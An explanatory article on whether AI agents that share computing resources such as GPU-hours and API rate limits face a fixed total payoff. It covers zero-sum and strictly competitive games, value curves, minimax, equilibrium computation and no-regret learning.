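# Is the total payoff fixed when AI agents share resources?

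## What do "zero-sum" and "shared resource" mean?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Its oldest model is the zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains, the others lose. In poker for money, for example, the players leave with the same total they brought, divided differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern concentrated on zero-sum games when they founded the field, and John Nash extended the field in the 1950s. In ordinary speech, people now use "zero-sum" to describe almost anything scarce.

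AI agents are programs that use an AI model to act toward a goal without a person approving each step. They often want the same scarce things, as when they bargain over a price for different owners, wait for the same processors, or draw on the same account. These situations are zero-sum only if the total payoff is fixed. If it is, two agents have nothing to gain from cooperating, and anyone who cares only about the total can ignore how they behave. If the total can change, the agents can make each other better off or waste most of what was available.

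### Agents, strategies and payoffs

The textbook chapter *Multiagent Framework* defines an agent as independent, meaning that it acts on its own information and has its own utility, a number that depends on the outcome and that the agent tries to maximize. A strategy is a plan that specifies what the agent does whenever it has to choose. The agents' strategies together determine the outcome.

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one agent, judged by that agent's own objective. The outcome may be a sum of money, a finished job or a lost match, but game theory works only with the players' evaluations of it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains. Two agents can get quite different payoffs from the same hour of computing time.

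In the game of matching pennies, for example, Alice and Bob simultaneously choose heads or tails. Alice wins if their choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. Each cell lists Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Alice: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. None of the four cells is an equilibrium, because in each the loser would gain by switching. But the agents may also randomize, which game theorists call playing a mixed strategy, and they then judge a strategy by its average payoff. If Alice and Bob both toss a fair coin, each expects 1/2 and can't improve on it by changing strategy alone, so that pair of strategies is the equilibrium. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if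 the players may randomize.

### Why the sum depends on the scale

The two payoffs in every cell of the table add up to 1. A game is constant-sum if Alice's payoff plus Bob's equals the same number, *c*, in every outcome, and zero-sum if *c* is 0. *Game Theory intro*, a set of lecture slides from UBC, notes that one may always take *c* to be 0 for convenience. This works because subtracting *c*/2 from each agent's payoff in every outcome makes the sum zero without changing how either agent should play. In matching pennies, the winner then gets +1/2 and the loser −1/2 in all four cells.

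One could equally well subtract the whole 1 from Alice's payoffs, so that she gets 0 when she wins and −1 when she loses, while Bob still gets 0 or 1. The sum is again zero, and the game now looks unfair to Alice, though nothing about it has changed. This example comes from an online essay, *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer*, which also multiplies Alice's original payoffs by 100 and leaves Bob's alone. The payoffs then add up to 100 in each cell where Alice wins and to 1 in each cell where Bob wins. By the definition above, the game is no longer constant-sum, though it is still matching pennies.

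Such relabelling is legitimate because many payoff scales can represent the same preferences. Replacing an agent's payoff *u* with *αu + k*, where *α* is positive and *k* is any fixed number, doesn't change which option has the higher average payoff. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) restates the textbook result that such changes also preserve every Nash equilibrium.

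Adding Alice's payoff to Bob's is like adding a temperature in Celsius to one in Fahrenheit. Each scale has its own zero and its own size of degree, and the sum depends on both. A meaningful total needs a common unit. Money is the usual choice, and a commenter under *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* proposed stating the unit, as in "zero-sum of dollars". A theft without damage is zero-sum in property, but it may be far from zero-sum in how much the thief and the victim care.

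### The strictly competitive game

Alice and Bob still have opposite preferences in matching pennies after all this stretching and shifting. A two-player game is strictly competitive if the players have opposite preferences over all outcomes and all gambles between outcomes. In such a game, if both players change their mixed strategies, either both average payoffs stay the same or one rises and the other falls.

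Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, proved that these are exactly the zero-sum games on other scales. Write *A* for the table of Alice's payoffs and −*B* for the table of Bob's. If the game is strictly competitive, then

*B = λA + μU*,

where *λ* is some positive number, *μ* is any number, and *U* is a table with 1 in every cell. Divide Bob's payoffs by *λ*, add *μ/λ*, and they cancel Alice's cell by cell. The converse is trivial, since rescaling does not touch anyone's preferences.

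Game theorists had long repeated the claim without proving it. Luce and Raiffa relied on it in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), and Robert Aumann stated it explicitly in a 1987 survey, while other writers treated strictly competitive games as a wider class than zero-sum ones. Adler and colleagues give two proofs, one of which is short. It starts by rescaling both *A* and *B* to run from 0 to 1. Because the game is strictly competitive, the two tables must have their 1s in the same cells and their 0s in the same cells. If the tables differed anywhere, there would be a cell where they differed most. By mixing the strategies that lead to a 1 with those that lead to a 0, the players could produce a gamble that Alice values exactly as much as that cell. Bob would then have to be indifferent too, so the average difference between the tables across the gamble would have to equal the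 difference in that cell. This is impossible, because the gamble gives some weight to a cell where the tables agree, which makes the average smaller than the maximum. The tables are therefore the same.

The condition about gambles is needed because two players can rank outcomes in opposite order without having wholly opposed interests. Take three outcomes in one row of a table, worth 0, 5 and 10 to Alice and 10, 9 and 0 to Bob. A coin toss between the first and last outcomes gives each of them 5 on average, while the middle outcome gives Alice 5 and Bob 9. Choosing the middle outcome over the coin toss therefore helps Bob without hurting Alice. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, warn that opposite rankings of outcomes do not guarantee opposite rankings of gambles. They also extend the theorem to a broader class that includes games with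 a continuum of strategies.

We can test whether a two-agent game is zero-sum, without a common unit for the payoffs, by checking whether any change would help one agent without hurting the other. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. If one exists among the outcomes or gambles over them, no choice of scale will make the game zero-sum. If none exists, the game is zero-sum on a suitable scale, so it is covered by results such as the minimax theorem, which concerns the payoff that each player can guarantee itself.

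The label "zero-sum" is much less informative when there are three or more agents. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a dummy player who receives minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. The original players' interests don't change, and they may still have every reason to cooperate.

### General-sum and mixed-motive games

In a general-sum game, the total payoff can differ between outcomes. At one end of this class are common-interest games, where whatever is good for one agent is equally good for the others, as when two warehouse robots share a single objective. Mixed-motive games fall between common interest and strict competition, with agents whose interests partly agree and partly conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching unit *Mixed Motive Settings* classifies virtually all human interactions as mixed-motive. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced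 AI* (2025) expects the same of interactions between AI agents that serve their users faithfully, on the grounds that such agents would mirror the mixture of cooperation and competition in human society.

For example, two agents might each hold a result that the other could use. Sharing a result lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. If both share, each gets 2. If only one shares, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. If neither shares, each gets 0. In a common unit, the total is 4, 2 or 0 respectively. Each agent does better by withholding, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for neither to share, which gives the lowest total.

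A game can have the same equilibrium as a zero-sum game even though its total payoff varies, and this game is an example. Suppose we subtract 2 from each agent's payoff whenever the other agent shares. An agent cannot influence that deduction, so its best choice is still to withhold. But the payoffs are now 0 and 0 if both share or neither does, and −1 and 1 if only one does, so they always sum to zero. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) calls games that can be converted this way "invariant-zero-sum". The converted game can still be used to predict what the agents will do, but not to work out what their choices are worth, because it no longer shows that both agents do better when they both share than when neither does.

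### Two meanings of "positive-sum"

People call an interaction positive-sum when it leaves the parties with more in total than they would have had without it. Economists call the excess, measured in a common unit such as money, the surplus. Many people also use "positive-sum" to mean that everyone gains, which is a different claim. An April 2026 post, *Positive sum doesn’t mean “win-win”*, gives a simple counterexample in which one party gets $5 and the other loses $2, so the total rises by $3. In one of its more realistic cases, several companies race to bring out the same invention. The winner and the public may gain far more than the losers spent, but the losers have still wasted their money.

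The winners could in principle compensate the losers so that everyone ends up better off. This requires that the gains can be transferred and divided, that everyone knows how much each party gained or lost, and that the winners can commit beforehand, since afterwards they would rather keep the money. Buyers' gains at an auction often don't meet the first condition. A buyer who values a good far above its price has made a real gain but has no extra cash to hand over.

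Calling a sum "positive" also requires a baseline to compare it with. Another commenter under *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* imagines two people who arm-wrestle for a candy bar. The same match is zero-sum in candy if they would otherwise have had to divide the bar, positive-sum if they would otherwise have had none, and negative-sum if each would otherwise have had a bar of their own.

### Rival and excludable resources

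Economists describe shared resources using two properties. A resource is rival if one user's consumption leaves less for the others, and excludable if somebody can keep people from using it. Cole and McGinnis, in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*, trace how economists identified the four combinations of these properties. Paul Samuelson separated private goods, which have both properties, from public goods, which have neither. James Buchanan added club goods, which are excludable but not rival. In 1977 Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources, which are rival but hard to keep people from using.

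A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a processor that runs AI models. While one agent's job fills the chip, no other job can use that hour, and the owner can refuse access to anyone who has not paid. That makes a GPU-hour a private good, like a loaf of bread.

An API rate limit caps how many requests a program may send to an online service in a given period, such as a minute. If several agents share one account, each request one agent sends leaves fewer for the others until the minute ends, and the agents cannot stop one another from sending more. Outsiders can't use the account without its credentials, but the shared allowance still fits the definition of a common-pool resource in CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, which requires only that members of the community cannot exclude one another. The degree of rivalry varies, though, because one agent's requests don't affect the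 others while their combined use stays well below the cap, just as an extra car does no harm on an empty road.

A cached result is the stored answer to a computation. It is non-rival because one agent can read it without using it up for others, setting aside heavy traffic on the server. It is a club good if it is behind a password and a public good if it is on an open server.

The last case is a renewable reserve, a stock that refills itself, such as a fishery or a fund that grows in proportion to what its users leave in it. Whatever one user takes is unavailable to the others, and if all of them have free access, the reserve is a common-pool resource. Unlike the request quota under a rate limit, which resets in full every minute no matter how much the agents used, the future size of a renewable reserve depends on how much its users take now.

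These classifications can all change. Elinor Ostrom insisted on distinguishing a resource from the rules people use to manage it, and excludability in particular often comes from the rules. An operator who gives each agent its own share of the request quota turns a common pool into private goods, even though the total number of requests stays the same. Rivalry applies to units of the resource, such as an hour or a fish, and means that a unit one agent takes is lost to another. Rivalry doesn't determine how much either agent would have gained from that unit.

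## Does a fixed amount of a resource fix the total payoff?

A fixed amount of a resource usually doesn't fix the total payoff. When agents divide a fixed stock, their shares always add up to the same number of units, but each agent's payoff depends on what it can do with its share. The total payoff is the same at every division only if moving some of the resource from one agent to another always raises the recipient's payoff by exactly as much as it lowers the giver's.

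Suppose a computing cluster, a group of linked machines, offers 100 GPUs for one hour, or 100 GPU-hours. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, divide the hours, and a third, Carol, will join shortly. Each agent has a value curve that gives its payoff from any number of hours. Alice's payoff from *x* hours is *u₁(x)*, Bob's is *u₂(x)* and Carol's is *u₃(x)*, all in a common unit such as money. To favor the zero-sum view, suppose that the agents use all 100 hours however they divide them, that competing for the hours doesn't lower their payoffs, and that the division affects no one else. Suppose too that each agent's payoff depends only on its own hours. Whether the total payoff is fixed then depends only on the value curves.

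### Three or more agents

Start with Alice holding no hours, Bob holding *y*, and Carol holding the other 100 − *y*. Now move one hour from Bob to Alice. Carol's payoff doesn't change, so the total stays the same only if Alice gains exactly what Bob loses:

*u₁(1) − u₁(0) = u₂(y) − u₂(y − 1)*.

The left side is the value of Alice's first hour, which has nothing to do with *y*. But *y* can be any whole number from 1 to 100, because Carol can hold whatever Bob doesn't. Every one of Bob's hours must therefore be worth the same as Alice's first. Call that amount *c*. If Alice and Bob trade places in the argument, every one of Alice's hours must be worth the same as Bob's first, which is also *c*. Putting Carol in Bob's place gives the same result for her. So each value curve is a straight line, and all the lines have the same slope:

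*uᵢ(x) = cx + uᵢ(0)*.

The total is then 100*c* plus whatever the agents would get with no hours. With four or more agents, the argument works for any pair, as long as another agent can hold the remaining hours. Conversely, if every hour is worth *c* to every agent, the total is the same however the hours are divided.

This proof moves whole hours. If the agents can divide hours as finely as they like, a fixed total *K* means that

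*u₁(x) + u₂(y) = K − u₃(100 − x − y)*,

and the right side depends only on the sum *x + y*. Mathematicians call an equation of this form, *f(x + y) = g(x) + h(y)*, Pexider's equation. Glavosits, Házy and Túri (2023), in *Some remark on the functional equation*, restate a 1976 theorem by J. Rimán, according to which *f*, *g* and *h* must all be the same additive function, apart from constants. "Additive" means that the value of two amounts together is the sum of their separate values. The theorem is useful here because the cluster has only 100 hours, so the equation holds for positive *x* and *y* that add up to less than 100 and not for all numbers. Radó and Baker, in *Pexider's equation and aggregation of allocations* (1987), showed that a connected open region is enough, which this one is, and applied the result to allocation problems.

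An additive function with a lower bound on even one interval is a straight line through zero, according to *Orlicz valuations* (2015), though without any such bound it can be highly irregular. If an agent's payoff never drops below some floor, it has the required bound, so the conclusion for whole hours also holds for fractions of an hour.

The proof relies on each agent caring only about its own hours. Suppose instead that the agent with the most hours wins a prize, and agents who tie for the most share it. The total payoff then equals the prize however the hours are divided, for any number of agents, although no agent's payoff rises steadily with its hours. The single prize fixes the total, regardless of the supply of hours.

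### Two agents

The proof fails without Carol, because Bob's holding can no longer vary while Alice's stays put. Whenever Alice has *x* hours, Bob has 100 − *x*. Writing *C* for the 100 hours and *y* for Bob's share, a fixed total *K* requires *u₁(C − y) + u₂(y) = K*, or

*u₂(y) = K − u₁(C − y)*.

Alice's value curve can now have any shape, as long as Bob's is the same curve rotated 180 degrees. Suppose her payoff is the square root of her hours, so her first hour is worth 1 and her hundredth about 0.05. To keep the total at 10, Bob's payoff from *y* hours must be 10 − √(100 − *y*), which makes his first hour worth about 0.05 and his hundredth worth 1. At an even split, Alice gets 7.07 and Bob gets 2.93.

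If the total payoff is fixed and extra hours are worth less and less to Alice, they must be worth more and more to Bob. That would be odd for two agents with similar work. *BOA Constrictor* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes training jobs for AI models as getting a "diminishing marginal speedup from each additional GPU", and gives two reasons. GPUs that train a model together have to synchronise after every step, which takes time. Using more GPUs also means processing a larger batch of data at each step, and the model then makes less progress per example.

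Li and colleagues assume that every job has a concave speedup curve, meaning that each additional GPU adds no more speed than the previous one did. They acknowledge that measured curves sometimes break this rule locally, and they smooth out those exceptions. Under the mirror condition, any bend in Alice's value curve appears in Bob's in the opposite direction. If both curves are concave, neither can bend, so both must be straight and equally steep, just as with three agents.

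### How much the total can vary

The table shows the total payoff for four pairs of value curves. The columns use different units, so totals can be compared only within a column.

| Hours for Alice / Bob | Each hour worth 1 to both | Each hour worth 3 to Alice, 1 to Bob | Payoff is the square root of hours | Finished jobs, if each needs 60 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 100 | 300 | 10 | 1 |
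| 80 / 20 | 100 | 260 | 13.4 | 1 |
| 50 / 50 | 100 | 200 | 14.1 | 0 |
| 0 / 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

With square-root values, the total is lowest when one agent has everything, because an extra hour adds less to a large share than to a small one. Li and colleagues express the same effect in GPU-hours. A job that runs *s(k)* times as fast on *k* GPUs as on one uses *k/s(k)* times as many GPU-hours to finish. If the speedup were exactly the square root of the number of GPUs, a job on 100 GPUs would finish in a tenth of the time and use ten times the GPU-hours. The square root is only an illustration, and actual curves differ between jobs and change as training proceeds.

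The 3-and-1 column has no diminishing returns. Each hour that moves from Bob to Alice adds 3 and removes 1, so the total rises steadily from 100 to 300. Differences of this size do occur. *Heterogeneity-Aware Cluster Scheduling Policies for Deep Learning Workloads* (2020) compared how fast various models trained on two generations of NVIDIA chips, both now old. An hour on the newer V100 replaced nearly ten hours on the older K80 for a user training ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, but only two for a user training A3C, a reinforcement-learning model.

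In the last column, each agent has a job that is worthless until it gets 60 hours. An even split therefore produces no payoff, while any division that gives one agent 60 hours finishes one job. *To Give or Not to Give* (Brânzei, Lv and Mehta, 2016) calls such agents "single minded" and gives computing resources as a natural example. It also shows that finding the division with the highest total is NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem becomes manageable when there are only a few types of agent.

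All-or-nothing demand is common in AI training. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training cluster of 60 eight-GPU machines, where one slow machine can stall the entire job. The scheduler in *Kant* (2025) starts a distributed job only when it can supply everything the job needs at once. A job may be unable to start even when enough GPUs are free. In *COMPASS-ABS* (2026), a job made up of several eight-GPU pieces needs an empty machine for each piece, so it can't start on free GPUs scattered over partly occupied machines. Better placement of earlier jobs would prevent some of this scattering, but no scheduler could avoid all of it.

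All four columns assume that the agents use every hour. Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a fixed quota of 50 hours, each hour of use is worth 1 to either of them, and Alice has only 20 hours of work. Unless Bob can use her spare 30 hours, the total drops from 100 to 70, even though the value curves are straight wherever there is work to do. *DeepShare* (2026) reports that operators of shared clusters commonly set such quotas because they keep users apart and make allocation predictable, but that the quotas also make idle capacity hard to reuse. Even without quotas, hours go idle when there is too little work. Training jobs arrive in bursts, so a cluster of fixed size alternates between being idle and being overloaded, according to Li and colleagues.

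### A varying total and room for joint gain

It would be natural to conclude that two agents can benefit each other whenever the total varies. The 3-and-1 case is a counterexample. When Alice holds *x* hours, her payoff is 3*x* and Bob's is 100 − *x*, so

*u₂ = 100 − u₁/3*.

Bob's payoff falls in a straight line as Alice's rises. The rescaling theorem of Adler and colleagues, which Khan and colleagues extended, therefore implies that the two agents are strictly opposed. Alice wants to maximize her average number of hours, and Bob wants to minimize it. No division, and no coin toss between divisions, can help one of them without hurting the other. The total would be 200 higher if Alice had all the hours than if Bob did, but Bob has no reason to hand his over, since he would end up with nothing.

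Both can gain if Alice pays Bob for his hours. Suppose they start from an even split, where Alice gets 150 and Bob gets 50, and both measure payoffs in money. If Alice buys Bob's 50 hours at 2 each, she ends up with 300 − 100 = 200 and he ends up with 100, so each is 50 better off. Any price between 1 and 3 per hour benefits both, so they now agree that Alice should get Bob's hours, though they still disagree about the price.

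The payment has to be substantial if Alice takes all 100 hours and neither agent may envy the other, which means preferring the other's hours and payment to its own. Bob must receive at least 50, because otherwise he would rather have the hours and make the payment himself. Alice will envy Bob if she pays more than 150. *Two Birds With One Stone* (2021) similarly finds that, for indivisible items, achieving a high total without envy can require payments that are not negligible.

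A second good can serve the same purpose as money. Suppose Alice trains a model that runs ten times as fast on a new chip as on an old one, and Bob trains one that runs twice as fast, roughly the speedups from the 2020 comparison. Each has 50 hours on new chips and 50 on old ones. Measured in old-chip hours, Alice's share is worth 550 to her and Bob's is worth 150 to him. If Bob gives Alice 10 new-chip hours for 40 old-chip hours, her share is worth 610 and his is worth 170. If they had only new-chip hours to divide, their interests would be as strictly opposed as in the 3-and-1 case. Chaudhary, Ramjee and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters for Deep Learning*, built a scheduler that arranges such trades and tested a prototype on a cluster of 200 GPUs. The scheduler measures how much each user's jobs gain from newer chips and moves users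 to older ones without violating anyone's guaranteed fair share.

Agents may value parts of the same resource differently, so the total payoff can depend on who gets which part. In the online essay *"Zero Sum," Framing Games, and Pareto*, a family cuts a cake, and the children want more icing while the parent wants more of the chocolate cake underneath. Computing time can work the same way. Suppose that half of the 100 hours are in the morning and half in the evening, and that Alice values only the morning hours and Bob only the evening ones, at 2 per hour. The total is 200 if each gets the half it wants and zero if each gets the other half. Aumann, Dombb and Hassidim (2012), in *Computing Socially-Efficient Cake Divisions*, study how to divide a good whose parts are worth different amounts to different people. If each person must receive one unbroken piece, finding the division with the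 highest total is again NP-hard.

*Two Birds With One Stone* calls valuations "constant-sum" when all agents put the same value on the entire bundle. Alice and Bob meet this definition because each values the whole day at 100. But as the morning-and-evening case shows, that doesn't make the interaction constant-sum in the game-theoretic sense.

In the square-root case, unlike the 3-and-1 case, both agents can gain even without a payment or a second good. Suppose the alternative to sharing is a coin flip for all 100 hours. Each agent then gets 10 or nothing, which is 5 on average, whereas an even split gives each 7.07 for certain, so both prefer the split. Taking turns has the same drawback. If each agent gets the whole cluster every other hour, its average payoff per hour is again 5. Li and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that, with concave speedups, a job progresses faster on a steady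 number of GPUs than when it alternates between many and few.

With the 60-hour jobs, both agents instead prefer a coin flip for the whole cluster. An even split gives neither of them anything, while the flip gives each an even chance of finishing. If they expect to meet repeatedly, they can take turns.

The cases can be compared on a graph with Alice's payoff on the horizontal axis, Bob's on the vertical axis, and a point for each division. If every hour is worth 1 to both, the points form a straight line with a slope of −1, so the total is the same everywhere. In the 3-and-1 case, the line is still straight but less steep, running from 300 for Alice alone to 100 for Bob alone, so the total varies. In both cases, a coin flip between two divisions gives on average a point on the line, and some sure division already gives both agents the same payoffs. With square-root values, the points form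 a quarter circle, and the even split gives each agent 7.07, compared with 5 each at the midpoint of a straight line between the ends. For two agents who divide a single good without payments, the slope of the line determines whether the total varies, but there is room for both to gain only if the line has a bend or a gap.

Whether agents reach a higher total depends on where they start. If Alice already holds all 100 hours, an even split would raise the total from 10 to 14.1 but lower her own payoff by 2.9, so she will refuse it unless Bob can compensate her.

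Definitions of strict competition that leave out gambles hide the difference between these cases. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) defines it using only sure outcomes. Under that definition, dividing 100 hours is strictly competitive when each agent's value is the square root of its hours, even though both agents prefer the even split to the coin flip.

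### A checklist for real cases

A fixed amount of a resource fixes the total payoff if all of the following hold:

1. The agents use every unit, whatever the division.
2. The units are interchangeable, so that only the size of an agent's share matters and not which units it contains.
3. Competing for the units uses up nothing of value.
4. The division has no effect on anyone outside the group.
5. Each agent's payoff depends only on its own share. A single prize for the largest share is an exception that can keep the total fixed by itself.
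6. With three or more agents, every unit is worth the same constant amount to each of them. With two, one agent's value curve is the mirror image of the other's.

If the total does vary, three further questions help to establish whether two agents can both gain:

1. Can one agent pay the other in something that both value?
2. Is there a second good, or a hidden difference between units, that they could trade?
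3. Is there a sure division that both prefer to a gamble or to taking turns, or the other way round?

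## What stops being true when a game is not zero-sum?

The strongest guarantees in game theory hold for two players whose payoffs add up to a constant, and most of them fail once the total can vary. To see how, suppose two AI agents, Alice and Bob, each own some GPUs. Each can put its GPUs in a common pool (Share) or keep them to itself (Hoard). If both share, they can run larger jobs and get 4 each. If both hoard, each gets 2. If only one hoards, it uses the other's GPUs as well as its own and gets 3, while the sharer gets nothing.

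| | Bob: Share | Bob: Hoard |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Share** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice: Hoard** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The total is 8, 4 or 3. If Bob shares, Alice does better by sharing too (4 instead of 3), and if he hoards, she does better by hoarding (2 instead of 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. By contrast, in the earlier game where two agents could send each other results, withholding was best whatever the other agent did.

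### Worst-case play

A cautious agent can pick the strategy whose worst result is least bad. In matching pennies, where the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, Alice may end up with 0 if she always plays heads. If she tosses a fair coin, she gets 1/2 on average whatever Bob does. If Bob tosses a fair coin too, she can't average more than 1/2. So the most Alice can guarantee herself equals the least Bob can hold her to.

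John von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two numbers coincide in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, as long as the players may randomize. Write *u(x, y)* for Alice's average payoff when she plays the mixed strategy *x* and Bob plays *y*. Then

max over *x* of min over *y* of *u(x, y)* = min over *y* of max over *x* of *u(x, y)* = *v*.

This is the minimax theorem, and *v* is the value of the game. Alice can secure *v* without knowing anything about Bob, and she can't get more if Bob plays well. If the payoffs always add up to *c*, Bob can secure *c − v*, so the two guarantees add up to the whole total and leave nothing to bargain over.

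In Share and Hoard, Alice's worst payoff is 0 if she shares and 2 if she hoards. Randomizing doesn't help, because if she shares with probability *q* and Bob hoards, her expected payoff is only 2(1 − *q*). So worst-case play means hoarding. The minimax theorem still applies to Alice's payoffs taken on their own, and Bob can hold her to 2 by hoarding. But if Alice shares, hoarding lowers Bob's own payoff by 1, so he would do it only out of spite or suspicion. The two players' guarantees of 2 each add up to 4, half of the 8 available.

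An agent may still choose worst-case play as a safeguard. Here it at least leads to an equilibrium, since neither agent wants to share while the other hoards. It doesn't in some other games, such as chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. Both swerve if they play for the worst case, but each would rather drive on if they knew the other was going to swerve.

### Equilibria with different totals

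A zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but the players don't need to agree on one. Suppose that (*x, y*) and (*x′, y′*) are both equilibria. Alice wants *u* to be large and Bob wants it to be small, and at an equilibrium neither can do better alone, so

*u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y)*.

The chain of inequalities starts and ends with the same payoff, so all the payoffs in it are equal. If Alice plays her part of one equilibrium and Bob plays his part of the other, they get the same payoffs as in either equilibrium, and their strategies also form an equilibrium. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable.

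Share and Hoard has three equilibria. The total payoff is 8 if both agents share and 4 if both hoard. In the third equilibrium, each agent shares with probability 2/3. The expected payoff is then 4 × 2/3 from sharing and 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 from hoarding. Both equal 8/3, so neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. The expected total is about 5.3.

These equilibria are not interchangeable. If Alice plays her part of the sharing equilibrium while Bob plays his part of the hoarding one, she gets 0 and he gets 3. Each has followed an equilibrium strategy, but their total of 3 is lower than in any equilibrium.

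Both agents prefer the sharing equilibrium, but sharing is the better choice for Alice only if she thinks the probability that Bob will share is above 2/3. If she thinks it is 60%, she expects a payoff of 2.4 from sharing and 2.6 from hoarding. A fairly trusting agent may therefore hoard, and Bob has some reason to hoard too because he can work this out.

### Computing an equilibrium

Alice can find her best strategy in a zero-sum game by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under constraints that are all straight-line inequalities. In matching pennies, she chooses the probability *p* of heads and a guaranteed payoff *v*, and makes *v* as large as possible subject to

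*p ≥ v*, 1 − *p ≥ v*, and 0 ≤ *p* ≤ 1.

The first constraint applies when Bob plays heads, and the second when he plays tails. The solution is *p* = *v* = 1/2. With more strategies, Alice needs one constraint for each of Bob's options. Good algorithms solve such problems in time that grows polynomially with the size of the payoff table, for example with its square or cube.

This works because Alice can ignore what Bob wants. In a general-sum game, her best strategy depends on his, his depends on hers, and their payoff tables may be largely unrelated. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is PPAD-hard. PPAD is the class of problems that amount to finding a dead end in a huge network of one-way streets, where every junction has at most one way in and one way out. You start at a junction with a way out but no way in. The street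 from there must end somewhere, so another dead end exists, but the network may be exponentially large, and following the street could take longer than anyone can wait. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

PPAD-hardness differs from NP-hardness, which concerns questions that may have no solution. By Nash's theorem, an equilibrium always exists, so the only difficulty is finding one. Deciding whether some equilibrium reaches a given total is NP-hard, as Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989. That question is trivial in a zero-sum game because every equilibrium has the same total.

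These results are about the hardest cases. Share and Hoard is easy to solve on paper, and some zero-sum games are hard too. Linear programming is fast relative to the size of the payoff table, but the table for chess would have to list every complete plan of play for both sides. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives chess as an example of a zero-sum game for which the minimax value is inappropriate because nobody can compute it.

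### Learning from repeated play

Agents that can't compute an equilibrium may learn one by playing repeatedly. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the single best action in every round. A no-regret method is a learning rule that makes the agent's average regret per round fall toward zero, whatever the other agent does.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the average strategies of two no-regret learners approach an equilibrium. Suppose that after many rounds neither agent has an average regret above a small number *ε*. Let *x̄* be the average of Alice's strategies, *ȳ* the average of Bob's, and *v* the value of the game to Alice. Alice has earned, on average, at least what her best reply to *ȳ* would have earned, minus *ε*, which is at least *v − ε*. Likewise, she has earned no more than Bob's best reply to *x̄* would have left her, plus *ε*, which is at most *v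 + ε*. So her average payoff is within *ε* of the value, and neither agent could gain more than 2*ε* by deviating from the pair (*x̄, ȳ*). This result applies only to the averages. In matching pennies, the agents may keep changing their current strategies in response to each other forever.

In a general-sum game, no-regret learning guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of joint play, in which the agents' choices may be correlated, where no agent would gain by committing in advance to a single action while the other agent's play stays the same. Every Nash equilibrium is one, but there are usually many others. Suppose Alice and Bob share together in half of the rounds and hoard together in the rest, and each averages a payoff of 3. Against the same sequence of moves by Bob, Alice would have averaged 2 by always sharing and 2.5 by always hoarding, so she has no regret,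 and neither does Bob. Yet their average strategies, in which each independently shares at random half of the time, don't form a Nash equilibrium, because Alice would do better by always hoarding.

Two agents who hoard in every round have no regret either. Sharing would have earned Alice 0 instead of 2. This calculation holds Bob's moves fixed, so it ignores the possibility that he would have started sharing if she had. In Share and Hoard, the no-regret guarantee is compatible with any average total from 4 to 8.

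### Communication, commitment and threats

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players have nothing useful to tell each other. If a message from Alice led Bob to act in a way that helped her, that action would hurt him, so he should ignore her messages. In Share and Hoard, both agents want to arrange to share, so they have a reason to talk.

A promise alone is still weaker evidence than it seems. Robert Aumann observed in 1990 that in games like this one, each player wants the other to cooperate, whatever it plans to do itself. Bob's sharing raises Alice's payoff from 0 to 4 if she shares, and from 2 to 3 if she hoards. She would therefore promise to share in either case, so Bob learns nothing about her plans from the promise. But if he believes her, she has no reason to break it. Whether talk helps depends on what the agents already expect of each other.

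When a game is not zero-sum, a player can gain by committing to a move first. Suppose Alice puts her GPUs in the pool where Bob can see them, and cannot withdraw them. Bob now gets 4 if he shares and 3 if he doesn't, so he shares, and the total is 8. In matching pennies, which is zero-sum, Alice would lose by moving first, because Bob would see her coin and choose the opposite side. She could safely announce that she will toss a fair coin, but she would gain nothing by it.

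Threats also require a total that can vary. Alice might refuse to share unless Bob pays her 1. If he believes her, he pays, because he keeps 4 − 1 = 3, which is more than the 2 he would get if both hoarded. But carrying out the threat would leave Alice with 2 instead of 4, so Bob may doubt that she would do it. In a zero-sum game, Alice can't make such a threat, because anything that hurts Bob helps her and she would do it anyway. Contracts and mediators can affect the total partly because they can make promises and threats more believable.

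### Three or more agents

All of these zero-sum guarantees are for two players. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced a dummy player who can make any game zero-sum. If Carol takes this role in Share and Hoard, she gets −8 if both share, −4 if both hoard and −3 otherwise, while Alice and Bob keep the same clashing equilibria. Adding a dummy player turns every two-player general-sum game into a three-player zero-sum game, so finding an equilibrium in three-player zero-sum games is also PPAD-hard.

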